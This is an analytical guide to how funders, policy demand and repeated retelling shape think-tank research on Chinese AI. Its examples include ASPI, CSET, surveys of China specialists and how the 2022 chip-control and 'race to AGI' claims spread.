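The best evidence that funding affects the work concerns which questions get studied. Capital Brief's *ASPI suspends China research as Trump’s cuts bite* reported that ASPI suspended some of its research on China in 2025 after the Trump administration paused State Department grants. ASPI suspended the research because it could no longer afford it, not because China had become less worth studying. Saving Seafood (2025), a fishing-industry site that follows ASPI's work on Chinese fleets, cited a *Wall Street Journal* figure of about $1.2 million for the lost funding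 but attributed the money to USAID, the American aid agency. The State Department seems a more likely source, since ASPI itself names it as a past funder. The loss was about a tenth of ASPI's yearly revenue if the figure was in Australian dollars, and more if it was in American dollars.

CSET has had more freedom. Dewey Murdick, then its director, said in 2021 that Open Philanthropy's money let researchers pursue the most important topics without short-term deliverables. According to CSET's funding policy, the research agenda comes from policymakers' questions and the staff's own ideas. But the grant's purpose limits that freedom. Tessa Baker, then CSET's director of operations, told The Hoya that the funder could trust the centre to pursue the mission stated in the grant agreement. Because the founding grant is for work on security and AI, CSET is unlikely to spend it on unrelated subjects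 such as Chinese pensions.

Funders can also influence research through the choice of staff, and Open Philanthropy was unusually open about the part staff played in its grant to CSET. It cited the founding team as a reason for the grant. It thought that the founding director, Jason Matheny, broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible with a given sum. Helen Toner had worked for the foundation as a senior research analyst. The foundation also warned that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. Murdick had replaced him by the time CSET announced the larger funding in 2021, so the foundation must have been satisfied with the new leadership.

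A funder that picks people who already share its concerns has little need to instruct them. Still, the selection at CSET can't have been very strict, since Toner says most of the staff were not "AGI-pilled". Fellowships may spread a funder's influence more widely. Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown about $486,000 in two grants for policy fellowships on AI and cybersecurity, and it funded the Horizon Fellowship, which placed people in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. These programmes also train people governments badly need, and the public records don't show whether the fellows' views differ from those of other applicants.

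Self-censorship is much harder to detect, because a researcher who drops an awkward question leaves no record of it. The best-known American case, which did not involve China, came in 2017, when New America, a Washington think tank, parted with a team led by Barry Lynn soon after he had praised a European fine on Google. Google and Eric Schmidt were major donors to New America. Its president denied that Google had influenced the decision and blamed Lynn's conduct. Even if the denial was true, researchers elsewhere could have concluded that criticising a donor was risky.

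One partial test for self-censorship is whether a centre has published work that a donor would dislike. CSET has published at least one such report, *Which Ties Will Bind?* (2024), on how American technology companies' business in China could affect their decisions in a war. Google Research and Microsoft were already on its donor list, and Apple joined the following year. This is reassuring about those donors, although their gifts were small. A fairer test would be whether CSET has published a report that seriously embarrassed its largest funder, which few centres of any kind have done.

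When the largest funder is a government, the pressure can be political. The Australian government asked Peter Varghese, a former head of its foreign ministry, to review public funding for research organisations (*Independent Review of Commonwealth funding for strategic policy work*, 2024). John Anderson, a former deputy prime minister on ASPI's council, said the review would let the government "nobble" the institute's work. He added that Beijing would see it as giving in to a list of grievances from 2020, which included public funding for "anti-China" research. Anderson had an interest in defending ASPI, and so did the opposition senator who republished *Labor accused of payback against ASPI think tank*, the article that quotes him. Anderson was describing a power the government might use in future.

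There seems to be no public case of a funder rewriting a report on Chinese AI. That is weak evidence that it never happens, since neither the funder nor the research centre would want to publicise it. Centres mainly use rules to address concerns about interference. CSET keeps a register of its staff's outside interests, reviews it twice a year, and can remove staff from projects where they have a conflict of interest. ASPI told an Australian Senate committee that its authors write in their own names, that it discloses all its funding sources, and that it reports under Australia's foreign influence scheme where appropriate. These rules make interference riskier, but outsiders can rarely see whether anyone has broken them.

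A commissioner can do better with a contract that lets the funder correct factual errors but requires the authors to list every change it asks for. The contract should also let the authors publish even if the funder dislikes the result, because a funder that can block publication can suppress findings without editing them. Recipients may also influence what funders publish about their grants, even though those pages are primary sources. Open Philanthropy disclosed that CSET's staff had reviewed its page about the founding grant before publication.

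### Check the critics' money too

Critics of funded research usually have funders too. Transformer's article on Silicon Valley and the AI race argued that a group of technology leaders, investors and foundations, including Schmidt and Open Philanthropy, seemed to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about China. It included CSET and RAND in that group. The writer disclosed that Coefficient Giving was Transformer's main funder and also funded the Tarbell Center, where the writer was a resident journalist. Tarbell also paid for ChinaTalk's fellow, so a single foundation's money may support a research centre, its critic and a newsletter that covers them both.

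Given this disclosure, readers might suspect that Transformer went easy on its funder, since most of the article is about companies. They might instead suspect that it wrote what the funder wanted, since the article's call for international cooperation fits the fear of an arms race that Open Philanthropy expressed in 2019. But Transformer named its funder and criticised the ideas the funder had supported, which is some evidence of independence. Coefficient Giving's grants have helped pay both for research that informed the restrictions on China's chip supply and for journalism that questions the reasons behind them, so knowing that it funded a piece of work is a poor way to predict the conclusion.

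The same caution applies to governments. In *Australian anti-China think tank decried*, Zhao (2025) reported for the state-run *China Daily* that when ASPI suspended its research, the Chinese foreign ministry accused it of fabricating and spreading lies about China. The ministry also called an ASPI analyst's post about the lost money a self-exposure. It was right that American money had supported some of the work, as ASPI had disclosed. But losing a grant doesn't show that ASPI fabricated anything. To show that, a critic has to point to a particular claim and explain what is wrong with it.

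## Find the policy question behind the report

Most funders of research on Chinese AI want officials to use it, so a research centre has to please readers in government as well as its funders. Policy demand is the information that officials, legislators and their staff ask for, and when they need it. It affects even unfunded work, because analysts who want an audience tend to choose questions that people in power are already asking.

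### Questions with deadlines

A hearing, a pending rule or a surprise such as DeepSeek's release of R1 creates demand for quick answers. A rough answer within days is more useful to an aide than a good one months later. US House committees normally announce a hearing at least a week ahead. Translating and checking a single long Chinese policy can take longer than that, so a witness with a week's notice will mostly repeat what they already know.

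The questions "Who is ahead?" and "Do the chip controls work?" come up often, and each combines several questions with different answers.

"Who is ahead?" could refer to the best model, the number of users, or what factories and armies do with AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*, Americans were three times as likely to say China is the more advanced AI developer as to say the United States is, although many weren't sure. CAISI's tests suggest the United States is ahead, at least for the best models.

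In 2026, RAND researchers assembled data on 1,181 American and Chinese AI developers, partly because so many claims about the industry rested on a handful of firms and on official plans. According to *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), a newsletter post that reproduced part of the RAND report, only about a fifth of the developers in each country make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. A comparison of DeepSeek with OpenAI therefore leaves out most of the industry's work. More of the Chinese firms worked on robotics, self-driving vehicles and manufacturing, while more of the American firms worked on software, healthcare and cybersecurity.

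Whether the chip controls worked also depends on what a legislator asks. Hao Chen, a research fellow at Harvard, said in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen* that the controls had slowed China's leading AI labs but had also convinced Chinese companies that they must build their own chips. Chinese suppliers had less than 10% of the country's AI chip market before the 2022 controls and nearly 50% three years later. A legislator who asks whether the controls slowed DeepSeek may get a yes, and one who asks whether they kept China dependent on American chips may get a no. Chen's figures don't show how much Chinese suppliers' sales grew, because barring American chips would raise their share even if they sold no more chips than before.

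Demand for work on China was growing well before DeepSeek. *American International Relations and Security Programs Focused on China* (Berris, Costigan and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 82 American think tanks, university centres and charities in December 2020. Half said their budgets had grown over the previous three to five years for reasons unrelated to the pandemic. But one reviewer complained that many of the new "China experts" were interested in American policy towards China and did little to improve understanding of the country. Another said that few think-tank specialists on the Chinese military used Chinese sources. Respondents also named AI and the translation of Chinese documents as gaps in research. The growing demand had apparently led to more commentary, but there were still too few people to read the documents.

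Ten of the 82 organisations got more than half their money from the US government, and these ten worked mainly on military, security and human rights questions. Officials may have set that agenda, or they may have funded people who already studied those subjects.

### Ding's argument about the spread of AI

Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, thinks analysts who ask which country is ahead usually focus on the wrong thing. He distinguishes innovation capacity, a country's ability to produce breakthroughs new to the world, from diffusion capacity, its ability to spread them through the economy. A country that is much better at the first than the second has what he calls a diffusion deficit, and analysts who count only breakthroughs will overrate that country.

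The argument rests on economic history. Like electricity, AI is a general-purpose technology, which can change many industries, but only after firms reorganise their work around it. Ding's essay on the same theme, *China's AI Implementation Gap*, uses the United States between 1870 and 1914 as its main example. He argues that the country outgrew Britain and Germany because machine tools and interchangeable parts spread through almost all of its industry, and that dominance in new fields such as chemicals mattered less.

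Ding also points out that optimists and pessimists about China have both judged it by what it could invent. In 2020 Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt emphasised China's research spending and start-ups, while two Oxford scholars argued that China would fail to overtake the United States because it couldn't produce fundamental breakthroughs.

He set out most of his measures for the Senate Intelligence Committee in Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*:

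| Measure | China | United States | Date of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average world rank on innovation indicators | 13.8 | 11.9 | 2020 |
| Average world rank on diffusion indicators | 47.2 | 26.9 | 2020 |
| World rank for access to and use of digital technology | 83rd | 16th | 2017 |
| Firms using cloud computing | Less than half the US rate | Over 85% | 2018 |
| Universities with at least one researcher published at a leading AI conference | 29 | 159 | 2020–21 |

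For the first two rows, Ding took the Global Innovation Index, a UN agency's ranking of countries, and sorted its indicators into two groups, innovation and diffusion. For example, he counted the quality of a country's top three universities as innovation and links between businesses and universities as diffusion. He then averaged each country's world rank in each group. China ranked about 33 places lower on diffusion than on innovation. The United States also ranked lower on diffusion, by 15 places, a little under half of China's gap. These results depend on how Ding sorted the indicators.

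The argument concerns long-run economic growth, and he told the senators that it had less bearing on military power or control of supply chains. Slow cloud adoption in Chinese offices, for example, is little reassurance to someone worried about Chinese drones.

Ding also told the committee that its own 2022 report on protecting American innovation used "innovation" or "crown jewels" more than ten times and never mentioned "diffusion" or "adoption". This is weaker evidence of a blind spot than it sounds, because the report assessed a counterintelligence agency. Its subject was how to stop foreigners stealing secrets, and a small factory's failure to use the cloud is not a counterintelligence problem. But the report's wording does illustrate how the question someone starts with determines what they look for.

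### The evidence since 2025

All the figures in Ding's table predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022. There are many newer figures, and they contradict one another. Most of the figures below come from CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*. The second row comes from China Innovation Watch (2026), a newsletter that used China's official internet statistics, and the fifth comes from TechNode Global's report of a survey by the German consultancy MHP.

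| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Working-age people who use AI (Microsoft, November 2025) | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| People who use generative AI (December 2025) | 42.8% | 54.6% |
| Organisations using generative AI (SAS, July 2024) | 83% | 65% |
| AI use (McKinsey, March 2025; Greater China and North America) | 56% | 57% |
| Digitalisation of industrial firms (MHP, 2026) | 72% | 69% |
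| Factory robots in operation (2024) | 2,027,200 | 393,700 |

The first two rows support Ding, since both show ordinary Americans using AI more. But their figures for China differ widely. CSIS calculated that Microsoft's rate implies about 150 million Chinese users, while the official count was 602 million. Counting is hard partly because nobody can easily track who uses adapted versions of open models such as DeepSeek's (The Wire China, 2026).

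The surveys of firms mostly count against him, or at least suggest that China has caught up. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported a KPMG survey in which 81% of Chinese firms had put AI agents to work in their IT departments, compared with 69% worldwide. According to China Innovation Watch, China's economic planning agency cited figures from the research firm IDC showing that the use of AI in Chinese industry rose from 9.6% to 47.5% in a single year. That fivefold rise is fast enough to warrant checking whether IDC counted trials or changed its definition.

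American figures show how much the definition matters. SAS found that 65% of American organisations were using generative AI in 2024. The US Census Bureau's nationally representative survey of businesses put AI use at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Both could be right if SAS mostly asked larger organisations. But the gap between these two American figures is bigger than any gap between the US and China in the surveys of firms, so an analyst could support almost any conclusion by choosing which survey to cite.

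Robots are China's strongest case, since it has more than five times as many in its factories as the United States does. But China also has far more factory workers, and many industrial robots repeat a programmed movement without any AI.

Chen and Meg Rithmire make the fullest argument that China is now good at diffusion. They describe a system in which Beijing sets targets, local governments turn them into orders and investments, and big manufacturers agree to try the products. For example, the city government of Liuzhou invested 200 million yuan in the robot maker UBTECH to bring it into the local car industry, according to a summary by Harvard D3. Chen admitted that UBTECH's robots still need "much more improvement", so this part of their argument is largely a forecast. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US-China Commission, adds that China's cheap, open models speed up adoption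 and reinforce its industrial strength.

In the same 2023 testimony, Ding also said, wrongly, that China's language models trailed by "years, not months". By May 2026 CAISI put the gap at about eight months. His claim was about invention, so the error doesn't settle how well China spreads what it invents. But a "diffusion deficit" is no longer a safe description of the whole economy. On present evidence, Chinese consumers still use AI less than Americans do, Chinese firms probably use it about as much, and Chinese factories may be ahead.

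Western analysts no longer neglect the subject, either. Besides the work by CSIS and the commission, Scott Singer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* examines Beijing's plan to spread AI through society and whether it could cause unrest. But the new work is often still framed as a race, now to adopt AI, and some subjects are still left out. An aide preparing for a hearing on competition with China has little reason to ask how many jobs the spread of AI creates and destroys, and Chen said there are no credible estimates of this for China or anywhere else.

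### Do analysts feel pressure to sound tough?

Policy demand could affect an analyst's answers as well as the choice of question. The best evidence comes from *Under Pressure* (Cerny and Truex, 2024), a draft study of American foreign policy professionals. Cerny and Truex emailed 7,841 people at 102 American think tanks and other non-profit organisations up to three times between August and October 2023, and 495 took part, a response rate of 6.3%. They also interviewed 55 people, most with expertise in East Asia.

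Cerny and Truex included an experiment in the survey. They told a randomly chosen half of the respondents that their answers were anonymous, and asked the other half to type in their names, which only the researchers would see. If people exaggerate their toughness to protect their reputations, those who gave their names should sound tougher.

The respondents were less hawkish than Washington is reputed to be. Most had an unfavourable opinion of China, but only about a quarter thought the old policy of engagement had failed, and about a third thought the United States must act rapidly to contain China. More than nine in ten opposed declaring a new Cold War. One interviewee described this as agreement about the problem but not about how to respond to it.

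About 22% of respondents (108 people) said that they or their colleagues had experienced social pressure to express certain views on China policy, 71% said no, and the rest declined to answer. Because the question included colleagues, the share who had felt pressure themselves may be lower. The Wire China left out the colleagues when it reported that roughly a fifth of specialists "felt social pressure".

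Of the 75 cases that some respondents described, 60 involved pressure to be tougher on China, and the other 15 involved pressure to be softer or had no clear direction. About a third of the least confrontational quarter of respondents reported pressure, compared with 16% of the most confrontational quarter. That fits with pressure being mainly to be tougher, though people may also notice pressure only when they disagree with it.

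Giving a name made little difference overall. But among those who reported pressure, people who gave their names were more likely to call China an enemy, want it contained quickly, see its military modernisation as a serious threat and favour defending Taiwan. The differences were roughly a quarter to half a point on a five-point scale.

Direct interference seems to be rare. One survey respondent said senior colleagues had suggested rewording a paper to make China look more threatening than the author believed it was, and the author refused. More often, people noticed whose careers were going well. Interviewees also said officials wanted to hear certain stories about threats and dismissed more complicated information.

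One interviewee linked this to funding, saying that before funders give money, "they want to test whether you're going to be influential." Influence depends on good relations with policymakers, so an analyst who criticises both parties looks like a poor investment. If this is common, even a foundation with no view on China could reward analysts for telling officials what they want to hear. This is one person's account, but it suggests that what policymakers want could plausibly shape the work of researchers who never take government money.

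Chinese Americans in the interviews often worried that people would question their loyalty. This matters more for research on Chinese AI than for research on most subjects, because heritage speakers are among those best able to read Chinese-language sources.

### Discourse mirroring

Few people in the study admitted to saying things they didn't believe. It was more common to use what Cerny and Truex call discourse mirroring, which means framing advice in the prevailing language of threat to make it more persuasive. Interviewees described talking about the dangers China poses before making a more moderate point. One compared it to repeating what your spouse has said in an argument before you respond. Some organisations also avoided the word "engagement", especially with members of Congress. Hawks didn't report having to frame their own advice in more moderate terms.

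One interviewee guessed that colleagues make themselves sound about two points on a ten-point scale more hawkish than they are. If many people do this, each will overestimate how hawkish the field is from listening to the others.

A report on Chinese AI might open by calling it a grave threat to national security, then recommend on page 30 that American and Chinese laboratories share methods for testing dangerous models. The opening may be the author's real view, or it may be meant to get the recommendation read. Readers can seldom tell which from the report alone. It helps to compare the report with what the author has written for academics or said on a long podcast, and to take its findings from the chapters that present evidence. A busy official who reads only the first page may mistake its tone for the report's conclusion.

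### The limits of the study

With a response rate of 6.3%, the sample could easily be unrepresentative. People who resent the climate in Washington may have been keener to reply, or too nervous to do so. Only 31 respondents called themselves Republicans. Including those who lean Republican brings the total to 56, compared with 363 who were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Washington is a Democratic city, and weighting the answers to match it didn't change the main results, but 56 people are too few to describe conservative experts well. Cerny and Truex disclosed that they are both Democrats whose public views are relatively unconfrontational.

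Some people dropped out after being asked for their names, which left about 222 in that group and 273 in the anonymous group. Those who left tended to have friendlier views of China. Cerny and Truex argue that this made their estimates too small. It could instead have made them too large, because a group that loses its friendliest members will look tougher on China even if nobody changes an answer.

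The finding about people who reported pressure needs the most caution. Cerny and Truex call it exploratory because they didn't register it as a prediction in advance. It rests on 108 people divided between two groups. They asked about pressure at the end of the survey, so having to give a name may have influenced who reported it. They had registered a prediction that giving a name would affect junior staff most, but in the experiment it was senior people who gave somewhat tougher answers under their own names. Younger interviewees did, however, describe more pressure.

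None of the survey questions was about AI, and only 27% of respondents had expertise in East Asia. Nobody seems to have asked translators of Chinese machine-learning papers whether they feel pressure. They may feel less than Taiwan specialists do, or more, now that officials treat AI as a security matter. The study is good evidence that some Washington experts feel pressure, mostly to take a tougher line. It is much weaker evidence that the pressure changes what they publish, and it provides no direct evidence about reports on Chinese AI.

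### Are the customers more worried than the analysts?

A second survey included the people who create policy demand. *The Elusive Consensus* (Lin and Ralston, 2026) draws on answers from 1,270 American experts and 1,931 members of the public. The experts were academics, think-tank researchers and people who had held senior government posts under George W. Bush, Barack Obama or Donald Trump in his first term. The survey dates from December 2022, before Cerny and Truex's.

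Lin and Ralston asked policymakers, think-tank researchers, academics and the public to rate, from 0 to 6, how threatening the Belt and Road Initiative was to American interests. The initiative is China's programme of building ports, railways and pipelines abroad. The policymakers' average rating was about a point higher than that of each of the other groups. Republicans saw more of a threat than Democrats in every group. Security specialists saw more of a threat than other experts, and East Asia specialists saw less.

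Some respondents also read an invented statement attributed to China's foreign minister. When it said that China was forgiving or restructuring African debts, the think-tank researchers' score fell by half a point. No version of the statement reassured the policymakers, and one that appealed to fairness made them slightly more worried.

Both surveys found that experts disagree about China more than talk of a Washington consensus suggests. Lin and Ralston's result helps explain where pressure on analysts might come from, though they didn't study it. If officials are more worried than the analysts who brief them, an analyst who shares their worry will get a second meeting more easily. Former officials may also have had good reasons for their higher scores, such as secret evidence. A survey about ports and railways, taken weeks after ChatGPT came out, can't show whether the same gap exists on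 AI.

### Has China simply become more threatening?

Many analysts would say they have taken a tougher line because China has. Cerny and Truex themselves call China's foreign policy under Xi Jinping a key driver of the worsening relationship. Thirteen organisations told Berris and colleagues that they feared for their staff's safety in China, and some cited the two Canadians whom China had detained since 2018. China tightened its export controls on rare earths in October 2025, when it processed 92% of the world's supply, according to CSIS's *Surveying the Experts*. Some of this has very likely affected analysts' work.

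Eric Sayers of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told The Wire China that Washington has "a consensus of concern" but no consensus on what to do. As examples, he cited TikTok and the years of argument over investment in China. Some of Cerny and Truex's more hawkish interviewees thought the government still underestimated the threat.

The case is even stronger for AI. An analyst who thought in 2023 that Chinese models were years behind, and who was worried by 2026, could have changed their mind just by following the test results. The naming experiment's main result also supports this view. If most experts were only pretending to be tough, giving their names should have changed the answers across the whole sample, and it hardly did.

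The two explanations are hard to separate while China's conduct and Washington's mood move in the same direction. They diverged for a while in 2026. Drezner (2026), in *Fear and Loathing Among the China Hawks*, cited a *Politico* report, based on anonymous sources, that American officials were under orders not to disturb the truce with China before President Trump's visit. If the report was right, the White House wanted calm that spring, while the House committee that published November's report on Chinese models still wanted warnings. Comparing what think tanks wrote for each would be a good test of how much policy demand affects the findings, but nobody seems to have done it yet.

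### Rewrite the question

A reader can check a report in about 15 minutes. The reader first writes the report's question in one sentence and takes out any word that assumes the answer, such as "lead", "gap", "threat" or "losing". The reader then lists the evidence needed to answer the reworded question, including evidence that would count against the report's conclusion, and looks for it in the report.

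Titles are a good place to practise finding the policy question. Counterpoint Research's *Measuring China's AI Diffusion Velocity Lead Over the US* (2026) assumes that China has a lead. The Wilson Center's *The Deployment Gap*, subtitled "Why America Risks Losing the Robotics Race", assumes that America is at risk of losing. Ding's essay has the same problem, because its title assumes that China has an "implementation gap".

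| Question as posed | Neutral version | Evidence that may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| How big is China's lead in spreading AI? (Counterpoint Research) | In which country is each use of AI spreading faster? | Uses where America is faster; surveys with one definition for both |
| Why might America lose the robotics race? (Wilson Center) | What do robots add to output in each country's factories? | Robots per worker, productivity before and after, failed trials |
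| Why does China have an AI implementation gap? (Ding) | How quickly do similar firms in each country adopt AI? | Figures from after 2023, and from factories as well as offices |
| Do the chip controls work? | What have Chinese firms done since October 2022 that they otherwise wouldn't have? | Trends before 2022, smuggled chips, the quality of Chinese ones |

A loaded title alone isn't a reason to reject a report, because the author may have chosen it to attract readers and then considered the evidence fairly. If the report leaves out evidence against its conclusion, the conclusion may still be right, but the author has examined only one side of the question.

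Readers can then compare the publication date with the calendar of hearings and rules. A report that came out three days before a hearing probably answers the committee's question, which may not be the reader's. Anyone commissioning a new report can avoid much of this problem by putting the neutral question in the contract and asking the authors to write down, before they start, what they would expect to find if the answer were no.

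## Follow a conclusion from report to policy

Even a report that answers a neutral question can mislead people once others start repeating it. A minister's aide usually meets a finding in a news story or a colleague's memo, after several people have shortened it. It takes an hour or two to trace the finding back:

1. Copy the claim exactly as you met it.
2. Follow the links and notes back until you reach someone who had evidence, such as a dataset, a document or an interview.
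3. List the people who repeated the claim, in date order, with their exact words.
4. Mark what changed each time. Look for a lost "may", a wider group than the one studied, and an added cause or motive.
5. Find the decision that the claim supposedly influenced, and check whether the people who made it cited the claim or had other reasons.

Policymakers sometimes keep a report's uncertainty when they cite it. In January 2026, a group of House members wrote to the commerce secretary to oppose sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China (Office of Rep. Amo, 2026). They cited an estimate by the think tank CNAS that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, and they kept the full range instead of choosing one figure.

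### CSET's study of Chinese military contracts

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 AI-related contract notices that China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published in 2023 and 2024. They picked out the notices with keyword searches and language models, and checked some of the models' output by hand. They found 1,560 organisations that had won contracts and looked more closely at the 338 that had won two or more.

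| | State-owned companies | Research institutions | "Nontraditional vendors" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 40 | 55 | 243 |
| Contracts won | About 410 | 423 | 764 |
| Total value, where known | $242.9 million | $43.4 million | $100.8 million |
| Average value | $747,340 | $161,438 | $170,048 |

The number of contracts for state-owned companies is calculated from the other figures. A nontraditional vendor is a company that doesn't report state ownership on its website. Among the 338 organisations, nontraditional vendors as a group won the most contracts, but state-owned companies won about 63% of the known contract value. Of the 15 organisations with the most contracts, 11 were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. A journalist could therefore write an accurate story that emphasises either the nontraditional vendors or the state-owned and defence-linked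 organisations.

McFaul and colleagues stated the limits of their data. They had only public notices, so they couldn't claim that the sample represented everything the PLA buys. Many of the "nontraditional" companies almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state. The notices that gave a value totaled $535.5 million over two years, less than 0.1% of China's military spending if it spends $300 billion a year. The notices also listed only the three most competitive bidders for each contract, which makes every group's success rate look higher than it was.

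Under its strategy of "military-civil fusion", Beijing encourages civilian companies and universities to supply the armed forces. McFaul and colleagues thought this policy "may be yielding results", but their most important caveat was that it was unclear whether the policy had caused the pattern they found.

### What the coverage kept and lost

The study came out on 3 September 2025, the day of a military parade in Beijing, and the *Wall Street Journal* had an exclusive. Chin (2025) reported it in *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, whose opening paragraphs an Indian newspaper reprinted. In those paragraphs he kept the study's hedge about results, writing that the campaign "appears to be producing" them. But he also wrote that the data indicated the PLA had drawn on universities and private companies "more systematically" than the American armed forces had. The dataset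 contains no American contracts, so it can't support that comparison by itself.

Chin also quoted Bresnick on the policy risks. Bresnick said there was momentum in Washington towards a "sledgehammer approach because it's easy", according to *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, CSET's page about the article.

Defense One's *The big threat left out of Xi's parade* (2025) reported that state-owned companies still led, but left out the limits of the data. It quoted the study's finding that most of the vendors and research institutions were not under American sanctions, then added that China was "working to trick consumers around the world" into buying products that help its armed forces. McFaul and colleagues had not written about any intent to deceive. A company can be free of sanctions simply because the American government has not examined it.

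Defense One also made smaller changes. A university had won a contract for navigation software for "unmanned platforms". The study linked this to robotics, while Defense One described the software as helping ships find their position without GPS. Defense One named the well-known company iFlytek as a supplier, but the supplier in the study was iFlytek Digital, a former subsidiary. This mistake is less serious because iFlytek executives still appeared to own iFlytek Digital.

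The number of times a story has been retold is a poor guide to its accuracy. *China's deepening civilian, military AI ties pose challenge to US*, the Indian newspaper Daily Excelsior's summary of a South China Morning Post story, kept the study's point about the "difficult trade-offs" between openness and security.

Bresnick and McFaul left out the caveat about the cause when they wrote about their own study. *Foreign Policy* published their article on 7 October, according to CSET's *Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Military* (2025). In a passage that CSET reprinted in its annual report, they wrote that their data left "little doubt" that military-civil fusion was now "a reality". An official who read only the article would have thought the study settled a question that it had left open. Opinion editors want a firm argument, though, and Bresnick and McFaul may also have been relying on other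 evidence.

### Did the study influence chip exports?

On the same day as the article, CSET held a conference called China's AI Leap, based partly on the study. The main speaker was John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China. CSET later wrote that the study had "informed congressional oversight efforts" on exports of advanced chips to China.

The three public letters from that winter don't confirm this, because none of them cites CSET's study. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim wrote to the commerce secretary about the H200 on 3 December (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), and President Trump approved the sales five days later. The House members' letter followed on 12 January, and Moolenaar wrote his own on 28 January.

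Moolenaar took his Chinese military procurement records from an October 2025 report by the Jamestown Foundation, another Washington research group. His letter, which the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) published, was about Nvidia's technical help to DeepSeek. CSET had a larger dataset, but Jamestown had written specifically about how the PLA and the police used DeepSeek.

CSET's claim may still be true. Moolenaar's staff could have learned from the conference or from private briefings, and the study may have made them look for more procurement records. But the public evidence shows only that Moolenaar spoke at an event about the study and later made a related argument using a different source. Anyone evaluating CSET's influence could ask it which letter, hearing or question it had in mind.

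Moolenaar also went further than CSET had. McFaul and colleagues expected China's civilian and defence sectors to become harder to separate. Moolenaar wrote that military-civil fusion made it "impossible" to tell commercial companies from military ones, and he wanted the H200 rule enforced even if that stopped all sales.

Moolenaar's letter shows how quickly qualifications can disappear. One of its notes cites a brief by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, titled "China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties". In the body of the letter, he wrote that PLA units had "reportedly" begun using DeepSeek in places such as military hospitals and, citing Jamestown, that wider uses were being tested. His opening paragraph described DeepSeek as "now integrated" into PLA systems. Two days later, the headline of Channels TV's *Nvidia AI tech powering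 China's military* (2026) attributed a claim about Nvidia's own technology to American lawmakers. Each version is close to the one before it, but a reader of the headline would be unlikely to guess that some of the evidence concerned hospitals.

CSET has since published a second study from the same period, *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul. It examined thousands of requests for proposals, in which the PLA described what it wanted to buy, and found that the PLA was seeking AI for every domain of warfare. Neither these requests nor contract awards, which record purchases, show that a product worked. CSET nevertheless told its supporters that it was using these records to assess what China would do "before they do it".

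### Who designed the October 2022 chip controls?

Ideas can also reach government when the people who hold them take jobs there. One popular account credits former CSET staff with the chip controls of October 2022. It comes from a WIRED article that, according to Transformer's summary, traced the key work to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. Transformer named Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan.

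People who retell this account often merge several claims that have very different support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Matheny ran CSET and later worked in the White House | Documented |
| Chhabra and Buchanan had been at CSET and became White House technology advisers | Documented |
| These people did key work on the controls | Reported by WIRED |
| CSET's research gave them the idea | Inferred |
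| CSET's funder therefore brought about the controls | Inferred from the previous inference |

Matheny had left to run RAND by July 2022, three months before the rule came out, although he could have worked on it before he left. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the time, joined CSET's advisory board only in 2025, so his connection to CSET can't explain the rule.

The idea also had other sources. The first Trump administration had already restricted chip supplies to Huawei. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Eric Schmidt chaired, called for tighter controls on chip-making equipment. Matheny had also worked at the commission, so a proposal he brought to the White House might not have come from CSET. CSET had published a paper on the importance of AI chips, which shows that its staff knew the subject well but not that officials copied its proposals.

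Presidents also tend to appoint people who already agree with them. Transformer lists the business ties of President Trump's AI advisers in much the same way. Michael Kratsios was a managing director at Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, and Sriram Krishnan was a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The administration they served loosened the chip rules. A list of former employers can make either policy look inevitable in hindsight.

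Better evidence would be a dated memo, an early draft of the rule, or an interview with an official who opposed it. A researcher could also compare the rule's technical details with what CSET, other think tanks and the Commerce Department's own engineers had proposed. If the rule used an unusual threshold that first appeared in a CSET paper, that would be stronger evidence of influence than a CV.

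Transformer's summary wrongly lists the trained weights of AI models among the things restricted in October 2022, which affects this comparison. The government didn't announce controls on weights until January 2025.

### How the race to AGI became a common claim

The claim that China is racing to AGI has no single origin, but Sam Altman of OpenAI made an early version of it in 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites. He told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

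Other companies used a broader argument about competition with China to oppose regulation. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, describes Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, which a photographer captured. The notes included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that new competition bills threatened national security. Twelve former security officials then made a similar argument in a letter. *Politico* found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies.

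These examples belong to a different claim, because none of them was about AGI. The wording became more specific later:

| Date | Who | Message | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI | China's leaders will wake up to AGI | A trillion-dollar programme of computing and power |
| November 2024 | US-China Commission | America should race to acquire AGI | A programme like the Manhattan Project |
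| January 2025 | Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI | "America Must Win the AI War" | A five-point plan |
| March 2025 | OpenAI, advising on the AI Action Plan | American AI must prevail over China's | Data centres, government customers, looser copyright rules |
| August 2025 | Leading the Future, a political fund | Some policies help China gain "global AI superiority" | Candidates who favour the industry |

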